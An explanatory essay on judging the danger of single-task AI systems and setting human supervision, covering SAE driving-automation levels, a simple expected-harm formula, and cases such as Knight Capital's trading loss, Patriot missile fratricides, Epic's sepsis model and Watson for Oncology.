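# Dangerous Single-Task AI: Judging the Risk and Setting Human Supervision, from Question-Answering Systems to Driverless Cars

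## What a single-task AI system is and who supervises it

A single-task AI system, also called narrow AI, is built or deployed to do one kind of job, such as answering quiz questions, reading X-rays, trading shares or driving a car. Such a system can be dangerous without having anything like general intelligence. A diagnostic program can lead a doctor to the wrong treatment, and a driverless car can kill a pedestrian. The danger depends a good deal on what the system's output affects, and also on supervision, meaning a person's ability and duty to notice an error and to prevent or limit the harm.

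### One job or many

Alan Bundy (2017), an AI researcher in Edinburgh, gave two examples of single-task AI systems in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*. Watson, a question-answering program from IBM, beat the champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but could not drive a car or play chess. Boss, a self-driving car from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, could only drive. It won the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless vehicles.

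A single task can still be complicated. *Autonomous driving in urban environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes how Boss, a driverless car, combined satellite positioning, lasers, radars and cameras with three layers of planning software. One layer chose the streets, another decided when to change lanes and which car had precedence at a junction, and a third picked movements that avoided obstacles. Together, the sensors and software got the car around an 85-kilometre course. Boss was still a single-task system, because none of this would have helped it answer a quiz question.

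A general-purpose system can do many unrelated kinds of job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of producing text, images and video and performing actions on a computer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the familiar case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines such systems similarly, including those that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks and excluding self-driving cars as narrow.

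The border between single-task and general-purpose systems is less clear than these definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to other problems. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, would also count a model that works only in biology, if it can both solve chemical synthesis equations and write treatment plans. The test is how many distinct jobs a system can do, even if they all fall within one field of knowledge.

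### Misplaced trust

Bundy listed his machines to argue about where the danger from AI lies. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, rather than being a single scale like IQ on which machines pass animals and then people. In his view, AI systems have a combination of abilities that no animal has, with very high skill in one small area and none elsewhere. But people judge machines by analogy with other people. A world-class Go player is probably sharp in other ways too, so someone who watches a program win at Go assumes it has the same wider ability and expects it to work in situations where it will fail.

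His two examples of the result were a medical system that recommends the wrong treatment for a disease beyond its diagnostic range and a self-driving car that crashed in a situation nobody had anticipated. He thought such errors threaten individuals but not humanity, though he allowed for exceptions, such as a machine with authority over weapons of mass destruction.

In both examples, the system was doing its own job under conditions that its designers had not prepared it for. This is probably more dangerous than asking a machine to do a different job, because any driver knows that a car cannot diagnose disease, but the same driver may have no way of telling that today's road is more than the software can handle. Bundy's remedy suits this case well. He wanted AI systems to contain a model of their own scope, so that they could warn people when they were near its limits, and he wanted designers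 to have a duty to provide those warnings. His argument rests on a handful of examples and a plausible claim about psychology, and he offered no measurement of how often people rely on a system outside its scope or how much harm follows.

Bundy had seen many cycles of AI hype and did not expect general AI soon. He predicted in his article a "zoo" of specialised machines instead. Myriam Abramson, a reader, responded in the magazine's letters column that advances in deep learning made general intelligence imaginable in the near future. Bundy replied that she was extrapolating from success in narrow areas and that the goal still looked distant. Abramson's extrapolation was the better guide to where the field was going. By February 2026, as Bengio and colleagues report, general-purpose systems were passing licensing exams in law and medicine, writing working software and matching specialists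 on doctoral-level science questions.

His point about trust still holds for single-task systems, because it never depended on the forecast. A driver can't learn what one particular car can do from progress across the field. If anything, someone who works with a capable chatbot all day may be more likely to assume the car has similarly broad abilities, though that is a guess.

This point needs amending for general-purpose systems. People who infer from a system's skill at one task that it will be good at another are now often right, which makes the exceptions harder to predict. Bengio and colleagues call the performance of these systems "jagged" because in early 2026 the leading ones answered expert-level questions but still had trouble counting the objects in an image. They also cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output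 without enough scrutiny. Automation bias is a broader failing than the one Bundy described, since people can trust a machine too much even at its proper task.

### Systems that inform and systems that act

A contained system produces only information, which a person reads and may act on. Watson was contained, and so was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which, as Bundy remarked, could not move the pieces on a physical board. An acting system, such as Boss, changes the world directly, for instance by steering, trading or firing weapons.

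In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explained why accidents with AI might become a bigger problem. Systems that only give a recommendation to a human user, they wrote, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". By contrast, systems with direct control, such as machines that run industrial processes, can do harm that people may be unable to correct or oversee. The difference is that a person can reject a recommendation before it leads to an injury.

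This is a passing remark in a paper about other things, and no data support it. Its hedges ("typically", "relatively") matter. A person who can reject a system's output may lack the time, knowledge or inclination to do so. The diagnostic program in Bundy's example is a contained system, but its mistakes still affect the patient if the doctor believes them.

Whether a system is contained doesn't depend on how many jobs it can do. Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish a general-purpose model from the system around it. In their example, ChatGPT is a language model plus a content filter. The model can do many tasks because of its training, but what its output can affect depends on what people connect it to. Suppose a hospital deploys a large language model only to answer staff questions about drug doses. The model is still general-purpose, but the system is contained because its text goes only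 to a reader.

Developers can easily undo that containment by putting the same model into a loop with its environment, where other software carries out what the model writes and feeds back the result. Gipiškis and colleagues describe this as a way to build an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues regard such agents as riskier because people have more difficulty intervening before a failure does damage. A hospital that has judged its question-answering system safe would therefore have to judge it again if someone lets it place orders with the pharmacy.

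### Operating domain and safe stop

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions its developer designed it for. The term comes from driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard vocabulary from an association of transport engineers, calls this the "operational design domain" and includes geography, weather, time of day, traffic and road features. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle that may run only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. For a question-answering system, the domain is the range of questions it was designed to answer. Watson's domain in 2011 was general knowledge, and IBM later developed separate versions for healthcare and other fields.

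The domain largely determines how hard the engineering is. Driverless shuttles have run at airports for decades, because physical barriers keep everything else off their route. It is much harder to build a system that can cope with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather, even if it leaves more of the driving to a human.

The edge of a domain can be blurred. SAE International describes a motorway driving system that needs visible lane markings. When it reaches a stretch where they have worn away, it continues for a short distance by following the car in front or using a digital map. When the markings disappear again for longer, it alerts the human to take over.

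A safe stop, which engineers call the minimal risk condition, is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Ideally, the car leaves traffic, parks on the shoulder with its hazard lights on and calls for help. But "safe" only means safer than continuing, so stopping in its current lane can also qualify.

### SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a typical driver could manage). Most disputes about supervision concern the three levels in this table.

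| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Who brings the car to a safe stop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watches the road throughout and corrects the software | The driver | A motorway feature that holds the lane and the gap to the car ahead |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its domain | Stays ready and takes over on request | The person who takes over, though the software can sometimes do it | A traffic-jam feature that hands over on reaching a crash scene |
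| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain and copes with its own failures | Rides as a passenger, if anyone is aboard | The software | A ride-hailing car with no driver, inside a fixed area of a city |

Most people use "driver assistance" to mean Level 2, although SAE International gives that name to Level 1 and calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road because the software recognises only some of the events on it. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, and nobody needs to watch the road while the system is on.

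At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the car requests it. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice without having monitored it. The software keeps driving for at least several seconds after its request, giving the person that long to take over. A Level 4 car may also make a request, for example near the end of the motorway, but if the passenger sleeps through it, the car stops itself safely. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language glossary, separates the two levels by the reason you must drive when prompted, which is "to maintain safety" at Level 3 and only "to reach your destination" at Level 4.

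The definitions of Levels 3 and 4 include the warning that Bundy wanted. Manufacturers design these features to check that they are inside their domain and to refuse to engage outside it. Level 2, the lowest of the three, has no such requirement, so the driver must decide whether the road is suitable.

A level also reflects the manufacturer's intent, and no test can establish it. The manufacturer assigns the level, sets the domain and defines the proper use. SAE International states that a higher number does not mean a better system, and that failing to meet a level's definition does not make a system unsafe.

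### Who supervises, and what they can see

SAE International uses "supervise" only for drivers at Levels 1 and 2, who monitor the software and correct it as they go. In the wider sense, four kinds of people may supervise a system, and they see very different things.

Developers design and program the system. They see the design, the test results and any records returned from use, and they can rewrite the software, narrow the domain or add a warning. They do not see the patient or junction at the moment of an error, so they supervise before or after it.

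The operator is the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a hospital or a robotaxi company. It can see patterns across thousands of cases that no single user would notice. SAE International's list of operating tasks for driverless fleets includes checking that vehicles are fit to go out, dispatching them, handling emergencies and repairing them. The operator decides where and when the system may be used and who may use it, and it can withdraw the system. Unless it is also the developer, it usually cannot change the software.

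The user drives with the system, rides in it or asks it questions, and sees the specific case it is handling. A Level 2 driver can brake or steer at once, and the software must disengage immediately when asked. A Level 4 passenger has less control, because the software may delay disengaging when asked and the car may have no pedals. Someone reading an answer from a contained system can check it elsewhere or ignore it, and often knows facts about the case that were not in the question. But the user may not be able to see the reasoning behind the answer, which is why Bundy also called for explanations that users can follow.

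A remote assistant is a person who advises a driverless vehicle from elsewhere when it encounters something it cannot handle. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. An assistant can also supply a new path around roadworks. The assistant sees only what the vehicle transmits, generally after it has requested help, and does not steer or brake. Someone who steers or brakes from a distance is called a remote driver.

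Engineers often describe these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop". As Gipiškis and colleagues use the terms, a human in the loop influences most or all of the system's decisions, a human on the loop watches but seldom needs to intervene, and a human out of the loop rarely watches or intervenes. A doctor who reviews every recommendation is in the loop, while a remote assistant who waits for calls is out of it most of the time. Software can also supervise, and Gipiškis and colleagues mention rule-based filters and weaker, more reliable AI systems in that role.

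These labels all describe what people are supposed to do, so in SAE International's scheme, a Level 3 user who is asleep at the wheel is still the "fallback-ready user".

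## Deciding which single-task systems are dangerous

The supervision a system needs depends on how much harm it can do, so whoever plans to deploy one has to judge the danger first. They can learn little about that danger from how clever the software is. Two of the worst cases below, a stock-trading program and a missile battery, involved software that followed rules people had written in advance. Those systems were dangerous because of what they controlled, how fast they worked and how little the people around them could see.

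### Six screening questions

1. What does an output set in motion? Trace the output to the first thing it changes outside the computer, such as a doctor's decision, a purchase or a missile launch. If no possible output could hurt or ruin anyone, as with a chess program, the screening can stop here.
2. How long before harm? Compare the time between the output and the harm with the time a person needs to notice the error, decide what to do and act.
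3. Who is exposed, and did they agree to it? A trader who runs a program with his own money has chosen the risk. A patient may not know that the surgeon is using AI, and a bystander has agreed to nothing.
4. Can the harm be undone? A shop can refund a wrong charge, but nobody can reverse a death.
5. How many copies share the same fault? One tired doctor makes mistakes with one patient at a time, while a software fault is present wherever someone has installed that version.
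6. Would anyone notice an error? A crash is obvious. An alarm that should have sounded and didn't may leave no trace at all.

The answers should be considered together but not added up into a score, because a good answer to one question doesn't cancel a bad answer to another. If the harm is both fast and permanent, a person watching the output can't be the main safeguard, so the developer has to limit what the system can do. If errors are slow but invisible, someone has to check the records for them. If the people exposed never agreed to the risk, the operator should need much stronger evidence of safety than if it were risking only its own money.

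### Estimating the expected harm

A rough number helps when comparing two systems, or when deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost. The usual approach is to multiply how often something goes wrong by how bad it is, with an allowance for errors that people catch:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × s

- N is the number of times people use the system in a given period, such as a year.
- p is the probability that a single use produces an error.
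- c is the catch rate, the share of errors that someone stops before they do harm, so 1 − c is the share that gets through.
- s is the average severity of an error that gets through, in whatever unit suits the case, such as deaths, injuries or dollars.

Suppose a laboratory uses a program to read 200,000 tissue slides a year, and the program misreads 1% of them, or 2,000. If the pathologists catch 95% of these errors, 100 get through. If one in ten of those leads to a serious injury (s = 0.1), the expected harm is 10 serious injuries a year. If the pathologists get busier and catch only 90%, the expected harm doubles to 20, although the program is as accurate as before.

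Most of the six questions relate to these terms. For example, the time before harm and the chance of noticing an error largely determine c, and whether the harm is reversible affects s. But the formula has no term for consent, so a hundred injured volunteers count the same as a hundred injured bystanders. It also has no term for the harm the system prevents.

The average severity, s, is easy to get wrong because it should cover only the errors that staff miss. Those may well be the worst ones, since a case that is hard for the software can be hard for its supervisor too. Suppose that out of 100 errors, 90 are trivial (severity 1) and staff catch all of them, while 10 are grave (severity 100) and staff catch none. The average severity of all 100 errors is 10.9. Multiplying the 10 missed errors by that average gives a total harm of 109, but the true total is 1,000.

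Correlated errors are a bigger problem. If a thousand hospital alarms each fail on one day in a thousand, and they fail independently, about one fails each day and staff can cope. If they all run the same software and a shared fault disables them all on the same day, the average is still one failure a day, but there will be hundreds of days with no failures and then a day with a thousand, when nobody has enough staff to cope. A catch rate measured on isolated failures would be far too high for that day.

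An average can also hide a rare catastrophe. A machine that kills one person every year has the same expected harm as one that kills 1,000 people, on average, once every 1,000 years. But a ten-year safety record for the second machine has about a 99% chance of showing no deaths. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore write down the worst plausible outcome next to the average.

### Systems that act faster than people

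Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the SEC, the American stock-market regulator.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether the old code still worked. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused Power Peg's on-switch for something else. A technician failed to install the software on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. On 1 August seven servers ran properly, but on the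 eighth server the switch turned on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was full.

That server turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 19,000 trades per order. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for each of the 45 minutes. People had two chances to notice the problem. In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that identified the error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, lagged when trading was heavy and was not connected to anything that could stop the orders.

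Knight bore most of the loss, and it had chosen to run the program. But in 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some investors who had no part in that choice got a worse price (and others a better one). The SEC faulted Knight for lacking, among other things, a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check works at the speed of the program it is checking, which a person reading e-mail can't do. In July 2012, an estimate of harm based on Power Peg's record would have been zero, because the code had been unused for nine years.

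The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. One was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles in use worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they knew little about what else was in the sky because their communications equipment was still on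 its way from the United States. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to check before the system fired. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot over several decades, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how units kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor looked for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

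The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, attributed part of the danger to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many chances, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, instead calculated the rate per engagement. American units carried out 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. A pilot would care about the rate per flight, which was about one in 20,000, but an officer deciding whether to trust the computer needed the rate per engagement.

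Patriot also did its intended job. The Defense Science Board found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. Turning it off would have led to deaths too, perhaps many.

These shootdowns should not have been a surprise. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that this information was never included in operators' training. There had also been anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army became more confident in the automatic mode because nobody was shot down in that war, even though the close calls were a reason to be less confident.

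### Systems that only inform

Contained systems should do better on the second question, because a person has to read the output and act on it before it can harm anyone. Two medical examples show how much this safeguard depends on the circumstances.

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, sells a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They reviewed 38,455 past hospital stays, during which the program had calculated a score every 15 minutes. The program missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It also raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom only 843, about one in eight, had sepsis.

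The study measured the program's overall accuracy at 0.63. This is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 would be no better than chance and 1 would be perfect. Epic had reported much better performance, partly because it defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to mean much to patients or hospitals.

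The harm is hard to judge because a missed alert doesn't injure anyone directly, and doctors had often recognised the sepsis themselves. The program picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group it could most clearly have helped. The danger is that staff come to rely on the absence of an alert, or see so many false alerts that they ignore the true ones. The test measured predictions, so it can't show how many patients were worse off. It does show that hundreds of hospitals could use the same program without noticing how weak it is, so the program does badly on both the fifth and sixth questions.

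Epic released a considerably better version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and measured accuracy of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one there. But when the alarm was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct. The threshold score needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

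Surgeons have much less time to question what a navigation system shows them. TruDi, which is used in sinus operations, shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It is a contained system because it doesn't move the instruments. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, compared reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and after the change. In the roughly three years TruDi was on the market without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Between late 2021 and November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. Two patients had strokes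 after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

Nobody has established that the AI caused any of this. The reports are unconfirmed, several can describe the same incident, and the FDA warns against using them to assign blame. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection. The comparison also lacks N, the number of operations in each period, which is needed to estimate p. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, a twelvefold rise in reports would be close to what we should expect. Publicity about AI might also lead people to report more.

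The screening questions are still useful here. A surgeon who trusts a wrong position from the system can cut an artery within seconds, the damage may be permanent, and the patient is usually unconscious. Surgeons use the system because parts of the anatomy are hard to see, which also makes its errors hard to notice. These conditions would justify strict testing even before anyone knows whether the present lawsuits have merit.

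Such testing is uncommon. A 2026 article is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The FDA clears most of these devices because they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, which doesn't require a forward-looking trial of whether patients do better. Reuters reports that *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that missing information on clinical performance was one of the factors most strongly associated with a recall. This is a correlation, but it fits the Epic case, where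 a test by outsiders revealed the weakness.

### Can a single-task system threaten humanity?

Bundy had the Strategic Defense Initiative in mind when he made weapons of mass destruction an exception to his rule that narrow machines threaten only individuals. The project, which Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, would have used satellites to detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers to destroy the missiles before they reached orbit. It had to do this within seconds, which left no time for a human decision. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started the war the project was supposed to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already triggered missile-warning systems, but a person could still call off any retaliation.

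Bundy doesn't explain how lasers firing at nothing would lead to a nuclear exchange, but the Patriot's false track shows that an automatic missile defence can fire at something that isn't there. The harm formula is almost useless for a case like this, because nobody can measure p for a system that has never faced the real event, and s is so large that any guess at p produces an alarming number. The practical protection comes from c, which falls towards zero if the design leaves no time for a person to intervene.

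Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger take a broader view in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argue that each level of AI capability has its own typical catastrophes, and that some of these could happen well before a system can improve itself, for instance through automated weapons or malicious software. They collect scenarios, which is a good way to find dangers that others have overlooked but provides little evidence about how likely any of them is.

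People disagree mainly about how many exceptions Bundy's rule has. He had in mind a machine that makes a mistake while controlling something terrible, but a machine can also work perfectly for someone who wants to do harm. Drug-design models, for example, can propose toxins as well as medicines. If someone asks for a poison and gets one, the system has made no error, so p is zero and the formula gives an expected harm of zero however many people die. Deliberate misuse therefore needs a separate assessment of who can get the system and what else they would need to do harm. Harm can also come from many systems at once. Bundy cited the "flash crash" of 2010 as a sign of how exposed society is to very fast trading programs that compete with one another.

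So the answer is probably yes, but only through something already capable of mass killing, such as an arsenal or a person with a laboratory. Asking what an output leads to would identify the arsenal immediately. The question is less reliable for the person with a laboratory, because the harm comes several steps after the output and depends on that person's intentions.

### Are single-task systems the safer alternative?

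Some people who worry about general AI want developers to build narrower systems instead. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks at least one of the three is easier to control, and he argues that such "tool AI" could deliver most of what people want from the technology. His category is wider than single-task systems, since a tool can be fairly general as long as it doesn't act on its own.

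*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) points to harm that narrow systems have already done, citing fatal road crashes and the failure of IBM's Watson when the company extended it from quiz questions to cancer. Cummings attributes much of this to brittle software, which fails when conditions depart from a narrow set of assumptions, and to companies that treat an impressive demonstration as a substitute for testing. She also claimed that machine learning cannot reason from context as people do. General-purpose systems have since made that broader claim much harder to defend, but a single-task system in use today may still be brittle.

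These two arguments are mostly about different parts of the formula. Aguirre is worried about the largest possible s, a loss of control that nobody could reverse. Cummings is concerned with ordinary failures that recur because N is large and testing is poor. Aguirre claims that narrow systems are safer than general ones, so deaths caused by narrow systems don't refute him. To refute him, someone would have to show that a general system would do the same job with less harm, or that its worst failure would be no worse. But his argument is no reason for a hospital to be less careful with a sepsis alarm. A narrow system is easier to test because there are fewer kinds of situation to cover, but this protects patients only if somebody does the testing.

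Patriot's history raises a harder problem for the tool AI proposal, because it shows that a system can start as a tool and gradually stop being one. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, Hawley writes, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Upgrades then allowed the system to engage ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to take part in each step, and the 1991 war seemed to prove that the automatic mode worked. Patriot's only job was still air defence, but the operator's role had changed. In the original mode the system could not fire until an operator gave permission, and by 2003 units were using a mode in which it fired unless an operator stopped it.

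## Judging a system that only answers questions

A system that only answers questions does harm through the people who rely on it, so judging one requires knowing both how often it is wrong and what people do with its answers. Developers usually have plenty of evidence about errors but little about how people use the answers. For example, IBM carefully measured Watson's errors for a quiz show, then sold a product of the same name to cancer doctors on much weaker evidence.

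### How Watson answered a question

In *Jeopardy!*, contestants race to press a buzzer and identify whatever a clue describes. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so a contestant has to know when to keep quiet. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, explained how their program did this, usually within five seconds:

1. Parse the clue. The software analysed the grammar, looked for puns and picked out the word that showed what type of thing the answer had to be. In a clue about a chess move "invented in the 1500s to speed up the game", that word was "maneuver". (The answer was castling.)
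2. Generate candidate answers. Searches through stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts produced several hundred possible answers, and a quick filter cut these to about 100.
3. Score the evidence. Watson searched again for passages that mentioned each candidate, and more than 50 small programs rated how well the passages fitted the clue. One clue described a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594. The two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a program that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.
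4. Merge the scores. Watson combined different names for the same answer, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe, and turned all the scores into one confidence figure. It had learned how much weight to give each score from practice questions with known answers.
5. Answer only above a threshold. If the confidence was too low, Watson didn't press the buzzer.

Later steps could not correct an error in the second step. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for only about 85% of questions. For the rest, the best possible outcome was that the system gave its candidates low confidence scores and did not answer.

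Watson had no internet connection during play. It relied on texts its developers had collected beforehand, partly from the web. This made the system easier to judge, because the version they tested was the version that played, and nobody could mislead it by changing a web page during the game. The disadvantage is that stored texts go out of date, which matters more in medicine than in a quiz.

The threshold matters most for safety. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrated it with two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of all questions right. If the first system's confidence figures perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it can answer only the half it is most confident about and get 80% of those right. If the second system's figures are unrelated to correctness, it will still get 40% right however few questions it answers. Watson was much closer to the first system. By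 2010 it got about 85% right when it answered the 70% of questions it was most confident about.

Where to put the threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer brings a benefit B, a wrong one does harm C, and p is the probability that the answer is right. Answering is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

In *Jeopardy!*, a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so the break-even point is 50%, ignoring what the other contestants might do. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even point is 90%. A medical system faces both kinds of question, so it can't use one threshold for all of them.

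### What a confidence figure tells the reader

Watson made its best-known mistake in February 2011, in the final round of its first televised game. The category was U.S. cities, and contestants had to name the city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

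Contestants must answer in the final round, so the threshold didn't apply, and the question marks showed Watson was guessing. David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained that category names are often a poor guide to the answer, so Watson gave this one little weight (Rashid, 2011, *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*). Several American towns are called Toronto, and the Canadian city has a team in baseball's American League. Rashid put Watson's confidence at about 30%, while other accounts put it at 14%, with Chicago second at 11%. By either figure, the answer was more likely wrong than right. Watson had bet only $947 of its $36,681, so the mistake cost it little.

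A confidence figure should be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. One of Watson's developers said after the match that its figures met this standard. But calibration describes results over many questions, so it can't show whether a particular answer is right. It also holds only for questions like those the developers used to set the figures. A system that has learned from quiz clues may be badly overconfident about drug doses, and users couldn't tell from the figure. Nor is calibration enough to make the figures useful. The second imaginary system above could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 40% for every answer, but nobody could use its figures to decide which answers to trust.

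### From a wrong answer to an injury

A wrong answer can cause harm only if someone believes it and then acts on it. The term 1 − c in the harm formula is therefore the share of wrong answers that people believe, multiplied by the share of those beliefs that they act on. If people believe 20% of the wrong answers and act on half of those beliefs, they act on 10% of the wrong answers, and the catch rate c is 90%.

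Watson's wrong answer, Toronto, went no further than the first step because the quizmaster already knew that the answer was Chicago. A patient with chest pain has no correct answer to check the system's against. The action can also be a failure to act, as when someone with a dangerous headache reads that it is probably stress and goes to bed.

The formula misses a second path, in which the system gives the right answer among several wrong ones and the reader picks a wrong one. A developer who looks only at the output would record no error.

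### Watson for Oncology

In 2012 IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, to train a version of Watson to recommend treatments. The quiz version had learned from thousands of clues with known answers. Doctors may disagree about the best cancer treatment, so the new system's recommendations depended heavily on who trained it and which examples they used.

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018) revealed internal IBM presentations from 2017 that blamed much of the product's trouble on how it was trained. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on invented patients instead of real ones. They used from 106 cases for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example,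 the system recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are already bleeding seriously.

Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this recommendation came from a test and did not concern a real patient. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the documents. Fortune (2018) wrote that no patients were harmed, but that doesn't follow from STAT's finding. Establishing it would require checking what happened to patients whose doctors used the system.

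The hospital also defended the invented cases, arguing that treatment changes so quickly that old records reflect outdated care, and that invented cases can cover a wider range of treatments. This is a reasonable argument, and some outside experts agreed that the method could work if the invented patients resembled real ones. But one of them, Jonathan Chen of Stanford, wanted to see evidence that they did. Meanwhile, IBM's executives were telling the public that the system had learned from the hospital's historical patient data. IBM replied to STAT that it had improved the product through 11 software releases in a year and that 230 hospitals were using it.

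IBM's main evidence was a set of "concordance" studies, which measured how often the system recommended the same treatment as oncologists did. One of the internal presentations described these studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". The system can change a patient's treatment only when it disagrees with the doctor and the doctor gives way, and even a well-designed concordance study doesn't measure whether those changes help or harm. The same presenter warned that because IBM was already selling the product, the results of a rigorous study might embarrass the company, which is a good reason to do such a study before the first sale.

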